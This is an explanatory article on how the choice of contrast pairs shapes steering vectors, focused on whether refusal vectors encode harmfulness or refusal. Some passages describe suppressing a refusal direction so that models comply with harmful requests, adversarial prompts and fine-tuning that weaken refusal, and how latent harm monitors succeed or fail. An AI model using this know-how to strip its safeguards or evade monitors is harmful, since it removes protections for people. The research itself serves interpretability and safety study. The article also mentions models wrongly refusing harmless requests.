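# How the Choice of Contrast Pairs Decides What a Steering Vector Encodes

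## What is a steering vector, and how is it built from contrast pairs?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while it runs to change its behavior. The model's weights stay the same. Most steering vectors are built by comparing two groups of texts, one that shows some property, such as declining a request, and one that lacks it. The researcher runs the model on each text, records its internal state, averages the states within each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result should represent the property, but it will also include any other differences between the two groups, so the choice of texts strongly affects what the vector does.

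Steering vectors are one technique in a family called representation engineering, which Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) survey in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They draw on more than 130 papers and count over 100 released in a single year. Steering is appealing partly because it usually needs less data than further training and adds little computation when the model runs, as Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

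### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

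Layers can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so an activation can reflect all the text up to its token. The last few tokens of a prompt are therefore a natural place to look for signs of the coming reply. Because each layer works by adding to the residual stream, a researcher can add something to the stream too, and later layers will process it along with the rest.

With a chat model, the software wraps the user's text in a chat template, which places a marker before the text to open the user's turn and markers after it to close that turn and open the model's. To record activations before the model replies, a researcher must pick a reading position, the token at which to record. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two such positions. One is the last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's text,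 and the other is a post-instruction token, which belongs to the part of the template that follows.

### Two formulas

About the simplest contrast pairs in print come from *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026). For each concept, the researchers had a language model list 100 subjects and put each into a short template twice, which gave pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". A contrast pair is just this, two texts meant to differ in one property. Call the happy sentences the positive set and the sad ones the negative set. The steering vector at a given layer is then

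v = (mean activation on the positive set) − (mean activation on the negative set)

which goes by the name difference of means. To steer, the researcher takes the activation h of a token in some new text and replaces it with

h' = h + a·v

where a is the steering strength. A positive a pushes the model towards the property, a negative a pushes it away.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the happy sentences average (5, 2) and the sad ones average (1, 2), then v is (4, 0). The second number cancels because it is the same in both averages. Adding v at strength 0.5 to a new activation of (2, 7) gives (4, 7).

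Strengths are hard to compare across models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) scaled their vectors to length 1 before adding them, but still settled on a strength of 100 for one model and 2.5 for another.

With equally many texts on each side, the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference between the two averages. Matching the happy chef with the sad teacher, or shuffling the partners at random, would therefore leave v unchanged. Pairing matters when the researcher chooses the texts, because it puts every subject on both sides. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) distinguishes an unpaired dataset, which yields a plain difference between class averages, from matched alternatives for the same input, which reduce confounding by content. A confound here is any property other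 than the intended one that differs systematically between the two sides.

Researchers compare two vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions will usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.5 between two steering vectors is therefore far more overlap than chance would give, even though the angle between them is 60 degrees, which can seem wide to someone used to two or three dimensions.

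### From one pair to hundreds

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, August 2023) introduced Activation Addition, an early method that needed only a single contrast pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". They padded the two prompts to the same length, ran the model on each, and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer. They then multiplied the difference by a strength and added it to the activations at the start of a new prompt. With the "Love" and "Hate" vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A second vector, built from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer.

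These results are striking, but the researchers had tried various pairs to find ones that worked, and they also list failures. When a vector is built from only two short texts, it encodes any incidental difference between them.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that averages over hundreds of pairs so that accidents of this kind cancel out. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters. The researchers used 408 pairs for refusal. In one pair, the question asks how to plagiarise an essay without detection. One answer offers a tip about rewording, and the other declines and recommends original work. The researchers recorded the activation at each answer letter, averaged the differences within pairs, and added the resulting vector at every token after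 the user's prompt.

On 50 held-out multiple-choice questions, adding the refusal vector at strength 1 raised the probability that Llama 2 7B Chat gave to the refusing option from 0.74 to 0.89. The same strength did not change the average refusal rating that GPT-4 gave the model's free-text answers, which was 4.62 on a ten-point scale with and without the vector. The team found that larger strengths eventually degraded the text.

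Later work has made the method look less dependable than the first averages suggested. Braun tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 36 datasets of model behaviour and found that its effect varied between examples and was unreliable for many behaviours. It worked better where the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) still uses the same construction, defining a steering vector as the mean difference over a set of shared prompts, each with one response that shows the behaviour and one that does not.

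### Three ways to build a vector for refusal

Refusal is a good test of this method because it is hard to separate from harmfulness. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, so the two nearly always occur together. One occurs without the other only when the model errs, either by answering a harmful request or by declining a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Both Zhao and colleagues and Joad and colleagues therefore sort requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered. A designer who wants a refusal vector has to decide which groups to subtract from which.

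A prompt contrast subtracts the activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, all recorded before the model replies. In a loose prompt contrast, the two sets of requests come from different sources. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) uses harmful requests from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. This holds little constant beyond the chat template and the position where activations are read, so the two sets can also differ in topic, vocabulary and length.

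A tighter way to build a pair is to edit one request into the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?", filling the slot with a real, sensitive target in one version and a benign one in the other. The targets could be, for example, a private citizen and a public library. The topic, key terms and sentence structure stay the same while harmfulness changes. Refusal changes too, because Son and colleagues kept an item only if all six of their models refused the sensitive version and answered its control. This filter suited their purpose, which was to compare refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge. But it shows that even a perfectly matched prompt contrast can differ in both harmfulness and refusal.

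To separate refusal from harmful content, a designer can use a behaviour-sorted contrast, which takes requests of one kind and subtracts those the model answered from those it refused. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used harmful prompts on both sides, reasoning that this would help isolate refusal and reduce the traces of harmful content. Sorting takes care because a model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generated 25 outputs for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and kept a prompt only if at least 80% of the outputs scored clearly as refusals or at least 80% scored clearly as compliance.

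As a harmless example, suppose a model refuses "How do I kill a process on my computer?" but answers "How do I stop a process on my computer?" Harmfulness is fixed and the model's behaviour differs, but so does the wording, and the word "kill" is probably why the model refused. The design is weak because the two sides contain different requests, and whatever made the model refuse some of them (a topic, a violent verb, a more blatant kind of harm) will tend to be more common on the refused side. The designer can fix the broad category of request but can't directly control these other differences. A model that refuses nearly everything harmful also provides few examples of harmful requests it answered.

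The third option is a completion contrast, in which both texts open with the same user request, but one continues with a refusal and the other with compliance. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) followed "Explain dark matter." with "Sorry I can't" in one text and "Sure! Let me" in the other. They combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical refusal openings and 100 typical compliance openings to make 10,000 pairs, and averaged the activations over the tokens of the reply. Instead of plain subtraction, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The two methods tend to give similar vectors.

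Here the request is identical on both sides, so its topic, wording and harmfulness all cancel. The replies can still differ in every way. *Sorry* and *Sure* are different words as well as different decisions, and longer replies have more room to diverge. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models that handle images and text towards better answers to ambiguous questions, also warns that free-form responses may differ substantially in length and vocabulary, and that the vector may pick up those differences. Style alone can supply a direction. Kwon and colleagues built a second vector by contrasting refusals that include an explanation with bare refusals of the same harmful requests, and used it to draw out more constructive answers.

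Another problem with ready-made replies is that the designer, not the model, wrote "Sorry I can't", and did so for a request the model would have answered. An activation recorded there may reflect being partway through a refusal, which may differ from whatever leads a model to refuse in the first place. Contrastive Activation Addition also contrasts completions, but it shortens each reply to a single letter, which adds other complications.

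Papers call the vector produced by any of these designs a refusal vector or refusal direction, even though it may track harmfulness, topic or wording instead of refusal itself. What it tracks may well differ between designs.

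## Why does the vector contain everything that differs between the two sides?

Subtracting one side's average activation from the other's removes only what the two averages share. The resulting vector therefore keeps every property that is more frequent or stronger on one side, whether or not the researcher had it in mind.

### The additive model

Suppose a language model represents each property of a text, such as being harmful or being about crime, as a direction in activation space. The activation for text i is then

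h_i = b + s_i1·d_1 + s_i2·d_2 + … + noise

where b is a base shared by all texts, d_1 is the direction for the first property, and s_i1 is the amount of that property in text i. For a yes-or-no property the amount is 1 or 0, so its average over a set is the share of texts that have it. Call the shares p on the positive side and q on the negative side. Subtracting the averages gives

v = (p_1 − q_1)·d_1 + (p_2 − q_2)·d_2 + … + leftover noise

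Subtracting one side's average from the other's cancels the base and any property that is equally common on both sides, even one that every text has. Every other property stays in the vector, weighted by the difference between the share of texts that have it on each side. Using more texts reduces the leftover noise but doesn't shrink these differences.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same model. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The phrases differ in three concepts (adjective, color and texture), so the difference between their activations is the sum of three shifts.

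The model relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that properties correspond to fixed directions. Braun concludes that this almost certainly doesn't hold for every feature, but that it holds approximately for some. Whether or not it holds, v is the difference between two averages, and the hypothesis is needed only to split v into named parts. If crime-related wording shifts the activation differently in harmful and harmless requests, the combination of wording and harmfulness adds its own term, and v contains that too.

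### A worked example

Take an invented model with three perpendicular directions of length 1, for harm, refusal and crime as a topic. A researcher compares a harmful set of prompts with a harmless one:

| Property | Harmful set | Harmless set | Weight in v | Cosine with v | Cosine once topic is matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Refused | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
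| About crime | 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0 |

The vector is (1, 0.85, 0.7). Its length is √(1² + 0.85² + 0.7²), or about 1.49, and dividing each weight by that length gives its cosine. Someone who uses this as a harmfulness vector adds 0.85 units of refusal and 0.7 units of crime with every unit of harm.

Now suppose the researcher rewrites the harmless set so that 80% of it is also about crime, with questions such as "How do detectives lift fingerprints?" The topic weight drops to zero and the vector becomes (1, 0.85, 0), with a length of about 1.31. Its cosines with harm and refusal both rise, but their ratio stays at 1 to 0.85 because matching the topic does not itself change either weight. The new prompts might happen to change the ratio if the model refuses them at a different rate. For example, if it wrongly declined 15% of the harmless set instead of 5%, the refusal weight would fall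 to 0.75.

The example also gives every direction the same length, but lengths can differ in real models. If crime as a topic moved activations twice as far as harm does, its weight in the first vector would be 1.4. That vector would have a cosine of 0.73 with the crime direction and only 0.52 with the harm direction, even though harm is the property that differs completely between the sets.

Vectors from real data look similarly mixed. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) compared prompts and replies rated severely unsafe in a safety dataset with ones rated safe. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each difference between activations as a sum of a few learned parts. Then they steered with each part and had a language model describe the effect. In a middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the parts included cyberattacks, improvised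 explosives, human trafficking and misinformation. In a later layer, one part made the model claim that a request involved illegal or unethical activity, so a vector labeled "unsafe" also contained something close to refusal. The researchers kept only parts with distinct and recognizable effects, so the list is incomplete.

A confound can account for nearly the whole vector. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors built by taking a model's average activation on the examples it labels correctly and subtracting its average on those it gets wrong. If the failures are mostly in one class, say "contradiction", the successes will be mostly "entailment". The vector is then roughly the average for one label minus the average for the other, and adding it pushes the model towards a label without improving its reasoning. Using principal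 component analysis instead of subtraction led to the same problem. The paper suggests balancing the classes within both the successes and the failures, which would set the label's weight to zero, as matching did for crime above.

### When the directions overlap

Real directions are often not perpendicular. Braun cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. This overlap doesn't change the weights in v, but it does change the cosines and the effects of steering.

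Suppose the crime direction in the example has a cosine of 0.4 with the harm direction and is still perpendicular to refusal. When the two sides are matched on topic, v has no crime term, but its cosine with the crime direction is 0.4/1.31, or about 0.30, because the harm direction points partly along the crime direction. Better matching can't remove this overlap, because it comes from the model, not the texts.

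This overlap also makes the cosine a poor measure of how free a vector is from confounds. The unmatched vector has a cosine of 0.77 with harm, the intended direction, and the matched vector has a cosine of 0.76. A researcher who checked only this cosine would see almost no change, even though matching had removed a large confound.

A steering vector's cosine with "the harmfulness direction" could depend a lot on how someone found that direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction along which a model represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that reads the feature out. The two are guaranteed to nearly coincide only if both vectors have lengths close to 1.

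### What pairing does and does not change

Shuffling the partners in a set of contrast pairs leaves the difference of means unchanged, so what matters is how often each property appears on each side. Suppose one pair contrasts a harmful question about crime with a harmless recipe request, and another contrasts a harmful medical question with a harmless question about crime. The crime property contributes +1 in the first pair and −1 in the second, so it cancels, even though neither pair matches on topic. Matched pairs are the usual defense against confounds, and they help because they make the counts equal, including for properties the researcher never thought to count.

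Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoLexSteer* that the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format and framing, so they balance the two sides of their own texts. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", they ask it to guess each word from a list of clues. Both lists include *money* and *finance*, but the list for "bank" adds *teller* and *account*, while the list for "treasury" adds *bonds* and *reserve*. They also drop any pair whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.

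Dropping pairs changes the vector because it changes which texts are in the sets. Wang and colleagues' filters typically cut 500 candidate pairs to about 130. Reusing a text also changes the average. Hiramatsu and colleagues matched each unsafe activation with the most similar safe one in the same batch, so one safe activation could be matched with several unsafe ones. The average of these differences may not equal the plain difference of means.

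How the texts are paired affects how closely the individual differences agree in direction, even though it does not affect the vector. Braun found that this agreement predicts how reliably a vector steers.

### What a trained classifier does instead

Some researchers train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction. This can give confounds more or less influence than subtraction does. The formula for linear discriminant analysis, one such classifier, shows why:

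w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹·v

Here v is the difference of means and Σ_W is the covariance matrix of activations within each set. Multiplying v by Σ_W⁻¹ shrinks its components along directions in which members of the same set differ a lot.

In the original example, harm doesn't vary within either set, while crime varies considerably. If the properties vary independently within each set and every direction has an added noise variance of 0.1, the classifier's cosines with harm, refusal and crime are about 0.86, 0.43 and 0.27, compared with 0.67, 0.57 and 0.47 for the difference of means. The classifier's direction is closer to harm because harm happens to be the most consistent difference. If every harmful prompt ended in a full stop and no harmless one did, the full stop would be just as consistent, and the classifier would give extra weight to it too.

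Overlapping directions cause a different problem, which can arise even when the sets are perfectly balanced. In two dimensions, let harm be (1, 0) and crime be (0.6, 0.8), with crime equally common on both sides. The difference of means is (1, 0), exactly the harm direction. A classifier does better by ignoring crime altogether, so with little noise it settles on a direction close to (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to crime. That makes a good detector. But

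(0.8, −0.6) = 1.25·(1, 0) − 0.75·(0.6, 0.8)

so adding it to an activation adds harm and subtracts crime. The researcher balanced the topic, and the classifier brought it back with a minus sign.

A classifier's weights can turn away from the true concept direction to avoid unrelated variation. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) showed this in a toy experiment with simulated activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, described the same weakness in logistic regression while looking for a direction that represents whether a statement is true. They proposed the difference of means instead, which classified about as accurately and found directions with more influence on the model's outputs. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also distinguishes the direction perpendicular to a classifier's boundary from the direction in which activations shift. For steering,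 researchers usually want the shift, and the difference of means estimates it directly, including any part that comes from confounds.

### A confound planted on purpose

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm a confound can do. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as words about fishing and phrases about dog training. They sorted the instructions into five topic clusters by their activations, then built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single cluster.

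The tested vector, a variant of the difference of means, was the average activation for the target concept minus the mean of all the concepts' average activations. A language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent its English was. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

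With the skewed dataset, the score fell 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so if the vector has length 1, its component perpendicular to the topic is √(1 − 0.849²), or about 0.53. Raising the steering strength to compensate would also add more of the topic.

The researchers then used topic labels to find the topic direction and subtracted the vector's component along it. The score rose to 0.583, slightly above the result with balanced topics. The skewed examples evidently contained enough information about the concept, but the topic had been obscuring it.

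Their own method does nearly as well without topic labels. For each concept c, it computes a scatter matrix S_c, which records how far that concept's activations spread from the common center in every direction. It then forms

A = S_target − r·(average of S_c over the other concepts)

where r sets how heavily to penalize spread in the other concepts. The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target's activations spread most after that penalty. The method keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along them. Topic varies within the other concepts too, so most of the topic component drops out. The resulting vector scored 0.543 on the skewed data, 88% of what the same method achieved on balanced data, and its cosine with topic was only 0.071.

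This is good evidence that an unbalanced topic can spoil a vector, though the imbalance was deliberately severe and the test covered only ten concepts. The repair also works only if the confound appears in the comparison concepts, which would make refusal a harder case. If a model refuses only the harmful prompts, refusal varies only in the target set, so we shouldn't expect the projection to remove it.

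### Why outputs can't single out one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector can't be identified by its effects, because many different vectors can produce the same outputs. By their argument, a researcher who finds that adding v makes the model refuse can't conclude that v is the refusal direction.

Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. For a small steering strength a,

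new logits ≈ old logits + a·J·v

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each logit changes as each number in the activation changes. Suppose the later layers ignore some direction n, so that J·n = 0. Then J·(v + n) = J·v, and v + n steers just like v. So does v plus any multiple of n. Recall the earlier two-number example, in which the happy-minus-sad vector was (4, 0). If later layers ignored the second number, (4, 3) and (4, −10) would have exactly the same effect as (4, 0), despite cosines with it of 0.8 and 0.37.

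Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the model is smooth enough for the approximation to work, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that steering has some effect. The proof also needs ignored directions to exist, which these three assumptions don't guarantee. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has numbers, so J could in principle be sensitive to every direction. The evidence for ignored directions is that the outputs of large models depend strongly on relatively few directions. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are interchangeable in general only if their difference lies in a direction that the later layers ignore on every prompt.

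The experiments support a weaker claim than the proof. Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to these and scored the replies with trait classifiers. The average difference in scores was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, and by convention anything under 0.2 is negligible. They also compared the difference of means with a vector from principal component analysis. The cosines between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the differences in effect stayed below 0.27. A small difference could also mean that neither vector moved the trait much.

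Adding a perpendicular vector n as long as v did change the logits. In Qwen, the shift was 85% to 105% as large as the one from steering with v. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this shift was smaller than the gap between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length, with ratios of 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen. But a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so it is about √2 times as far from v as v + n is, and one would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the model did not ignore n at all. The ratios for Llama were mostly lower, at 0.47 to 0.68. The experiments thus show that different vectors can produce similar trait-classifier scores, which is enough to undermine an argument from behavior alone, but they don't show that the outputs were identical.

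More tests of the same kind won't distinguish v from v + n. More varied prompts might, if n affects the later layers on some of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath also suggest adding constraints, such as requiring the parts of a vector to be sparse or independent, but did not test any.

Joshi and colleagues prove that one such constraint works. They look for the explanation of many activation differences that uses the fewest concept changes per pair. Under the additive model, this recovers each concept's direction, up to its scale and the order in which the concepts are listed. Several concepts may change in each pair, and nobody needs to label them. But the proof requires that no two concepts always change together and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously, so it does not cover strict yes-or-no properties.

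For refusal, the first condition is the difficult one. If harm and refusal always change together by the same amounts, every difference is a multiple of the same sum, and no analysis of those differences can separate the two. A second contrast can separate them. In the invented example, the topic-matched vector is d_harm + 0.85·d_refusal. If harmful requests that the model refused, minus harmful requests that it answered, gave exactly d_refusal, then subtracting 0.85 times that result from the topic-matched vector would leave d_harm. The extra data must therefore include requests where harm and refusal don't occur together, such as harmful requests that the model answered. This is why some researchers sort requests into the four groups described earlier.

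## Does a vector from harmful and harmless prompts encode harmfulness or refusal?

A vector built from harmful and harmless prompts can encode harmfulness, refusal or a mix of the two, because the two sets of prompts usually differ in both. Which one it mostly encodes depends largely on where the researcher records the activations. At the last token of the user's request, the vector mostly reflects whether the request is harmful. At the template tokens just before the reply, and in the later layers, it mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

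### One direction that controls refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues searched 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, for a direction that controls refusal. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They computed a candidate vector at every layer and post-instruction token: the mean activation on the harmful requests minus the mean on the harmless ones. They then tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best without changing other output much.

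Adding the chosen vector made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for three health benefits of yoga. Suppressing its direction made them refuse harmful requests less often.

Neither result shows whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal, because either one could produce the same change in refusals. Suppose a model registers that a request is harmful, and this leads it to refuse. Adding a harmfulness vector would make the model register a harmless request as harmful and therefore refuse it. Adding a refusal vector would trigger the refusal directly. Suppressing either vector would reduce refusals. The results therefore don't support the assumption that the direction represents harmfulness just because it came from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers often made this assumption and used an activation's similarity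 to the direction to predict whether a prompt was harmful.

The selection also matters because the researchers chose among the candidate vectors by their effect on refusal. The chosen vector was therefore bound to be good at controlling refusal, whatever the other candidates encoded.

To test whether the vector encodes harmfulness or refusal, Zhao and colleagues examined the model's errors and asked it a question whose answer should differ between the two cases.

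### The same prompts at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction (the post-instruction tokens) are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared the last instruction token with the last post-instruction token. The model has access to the whole instruction at both positions, so a difference between them should reflect what it computes in between.

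They sorted requests into the four groups described earlier. The two groups in which the model behaved as intended, harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered, served as reference points. For each of the other requests, they checked at every layer which reference group its activation h was closer to. One of their measures was

s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless requests)

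so a positive s means that the request looks more like a refused harmful one. The model's errors are informative because the two accounts make opposite predictions about them. A harmful request that the model answered should have a positive s if the activations track harm and a negative s if they track behavior. In the middle layers, the errors fell as follows:

| Request | Closest group at the last instruction token | Closest group at the last post-instruction token |
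|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by behavior at the second. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighboring tokens on both sides, and the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of error grouped by harmfulness in every model.

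This pattern is plausible because the model computes the first word of its reply from the final layer at the last template token. If the reply will open with "Sorry", the activations must encode that by that point.

The clustering evidence has two weaknesses. The first, which Zhao and colleagues raise themselves, is that the model may have misclassified the requests it got wrong. If it classified a harmful request as harmless, that would explain why the activation at the post-instruction token falls among those for harmless requests, and the activations there could still be grouped by the model's classification of harmfulness.

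The other weakness concerns the last instruction token. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports that, for the analysis at that position, Zhao and colleagues used a run without the post-instruction tokens to decide which requests counted as answered. Mishra and colleagues repeated that run on 18 models and found that most of the drop in refusals came from incoherent output. For Llama 3 8B, the "harmful but answered" group grew from 39 requests to 226 without those tokens, but the share with real compliance fell from 88% to 10%. Most of the group would then be ordinary harmful requests followed by garbled text, which we would expect to sit near other harmful requests under either account. This weakens the evidence from that group but not the evidence from harmless requests that the model refused.

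### Reply inversion

Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, using the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction at the post-instruction token. They report that the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either one makes the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two vectors would have different effects.

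In the reply inversion task, the model answers a question about a request instead of carrying it out. The prompt states what the user wants, for example "User wants to make a cake", and asks whether this could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. A harmful request therefore calls for an affirmative answer, whereas in an ordinary chat it gets a negative reply such as "Sorry, I cannot". A vector that makes requests seem harmful should push the model toward "Certainly", while a vector that produces refusals should push it toward "No".

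The typical answers were:

| Steering | Answer for a harmless request | Answer for a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Harmfulness direction, added for the harmless request and subtracted for the harmful one | Certainly | No |
| Refusal direction, added for both | No | No |

The harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly" and "Certainly" to "No", as a vector for perceived harm should. The refusal direction left the answer to the harmless request at "No". This is weak evidence that the direction doesn't encode harm, because a vector with no effect would also have left the answer unchanged. The harmful request gives better evidence, because there the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", while adding a vector that encodes harm should have made "Certainly" more likely.

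In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer, since a model that really refused would say it can't help with the question. The reader suggested that the task might therefore show the refusal direction failing to produce a refusal. Zhao replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. The team measured refusal by searching replies for typical refusal wording, and in this task they counted "No" answers. They hypothesize that models learn during fine-tuning to use certain words to refuse, and that the direction mostly carries the signal for producing those words. If so, the direction may encode something shallower than a decision to decline.

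The experiment is good evidence that the two vectors differ and that the refusal direction doesn't make a request seem more harmful. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment at all, because the only visible sign of that judgment is a word that the vector may promote. Neutral labels, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, would make a cleaner test, since neither is a typical way to refuse.

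The effect of the harmfulness direction also varies between models. In a similar test, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, a first test flipped 23%. But in a stricter version, which matched the lengths of the vectors and compared the results with those of a random direction, the harmfulness direction flipped none and pushed the answers slightly towards "safe".

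Zhao and colleagues report other signs that a model's harmfulness and refusal signals can vary independently. Some adversarial prompts lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. Further training that makes a model accept harmful requests also has little effect on its harmfulness signal. The harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. The mix of harms in the prompt set therefore probably matters more for a vector taken from the last instruction token than for one taken from the template.

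### A test that compares models with each other

Mishra and colleagues checked the difference between the two positions on 15 models from four developers, using a method that does not depend on the contested group of answered requests. They looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that reflects each model's own decision can explain why the two models responded differently, while a score that reflects only the prompt can't.

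Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard, a score that Zhao and colleagues had proposed for detecting harmful prompts. At each layer, it takes the cosine similarity between a prompt's activation and the average activation for harmful prompts, then subtracts the similarity to the average for harmless prompts. The score is the mean of these differences over all layers. For each model, Mishra and colleagues computed the two averages from about 100 harmful requests the model had refused and 100 harmless ones it had answered, using the same requests at both token positions.

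For models A and B, take the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let π_AB be the probability that A's score is higher for a random prompt that A refused than for a random prompt that A answered. Define π_BA the same way for B's score and B's refusals. The disagreement statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose both models' scores depend on the wording in exactly the same way, and π_AB is 0.7. On these prompts, B refused exactly what A answered, so π_BA must be 0.3, and Π is 0. If each score tracks its own model's refusals instead, both probabilities can exceed 0.5. If both are 0.65, for example, Π is 0.3.

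On a set of 1,048 prompts, the median Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. For comparison, the model's own probability of opening with a typical refusal word reached 0.45. Mishra and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for whether a prompt was harmful and how many other models refused it. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds that this model refused by about 1.15 at the instruction token and by almost 5 at the template token.

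One harmless example shows the difference. The prompt asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama 3 8B answered it, and the score flagged the prompt only at the instruction token, presumably because of the violent word. Gemma 3 12B refused, and the score flagged it only at the template token.

Mishra and colleagues also tested single-layer directions on a second set of 2,248 reworded requests. Values of Π run higher on this set, but the comparison between positions is the same:

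| How the vector was built | Π at the last instruction token | Π at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests minus harmless ones | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Harmful requests the model refused minus harmful ones it answered | 0.15 | 0.48 |

The second row is a behaviour-sorted contrast, which a designer would choose to isolate refusal. At the instruction token, it isolated refusal no better than an ordinary prompt contrast, and at the template token it did only slightly better. In this comparison, the reading position mattered far more than the choice of pairs.

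Besides position, the method and the number of examples also matter. Mishra and colleagues trained linear classifiers at the template token to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Π was 0.25 with 100 varied examples of each kind and 0.12 with 2,000. The Latent Guard score, which relies on averages, can't adjust in this way and stayed at 0.41 with the same 2,000 examples.

A low Π shows that a score is largely independent of one model's own refusals, but not that it measures harm, since the score could follow alarming words or a tendency to refuse that all the models share. The refusal labels were also imperfect, because a reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. An audit found that these labels were mostly wrong for two of the models on the prompts that mattered, so the medians exclude both models.

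### How the two vectors relate at different depths

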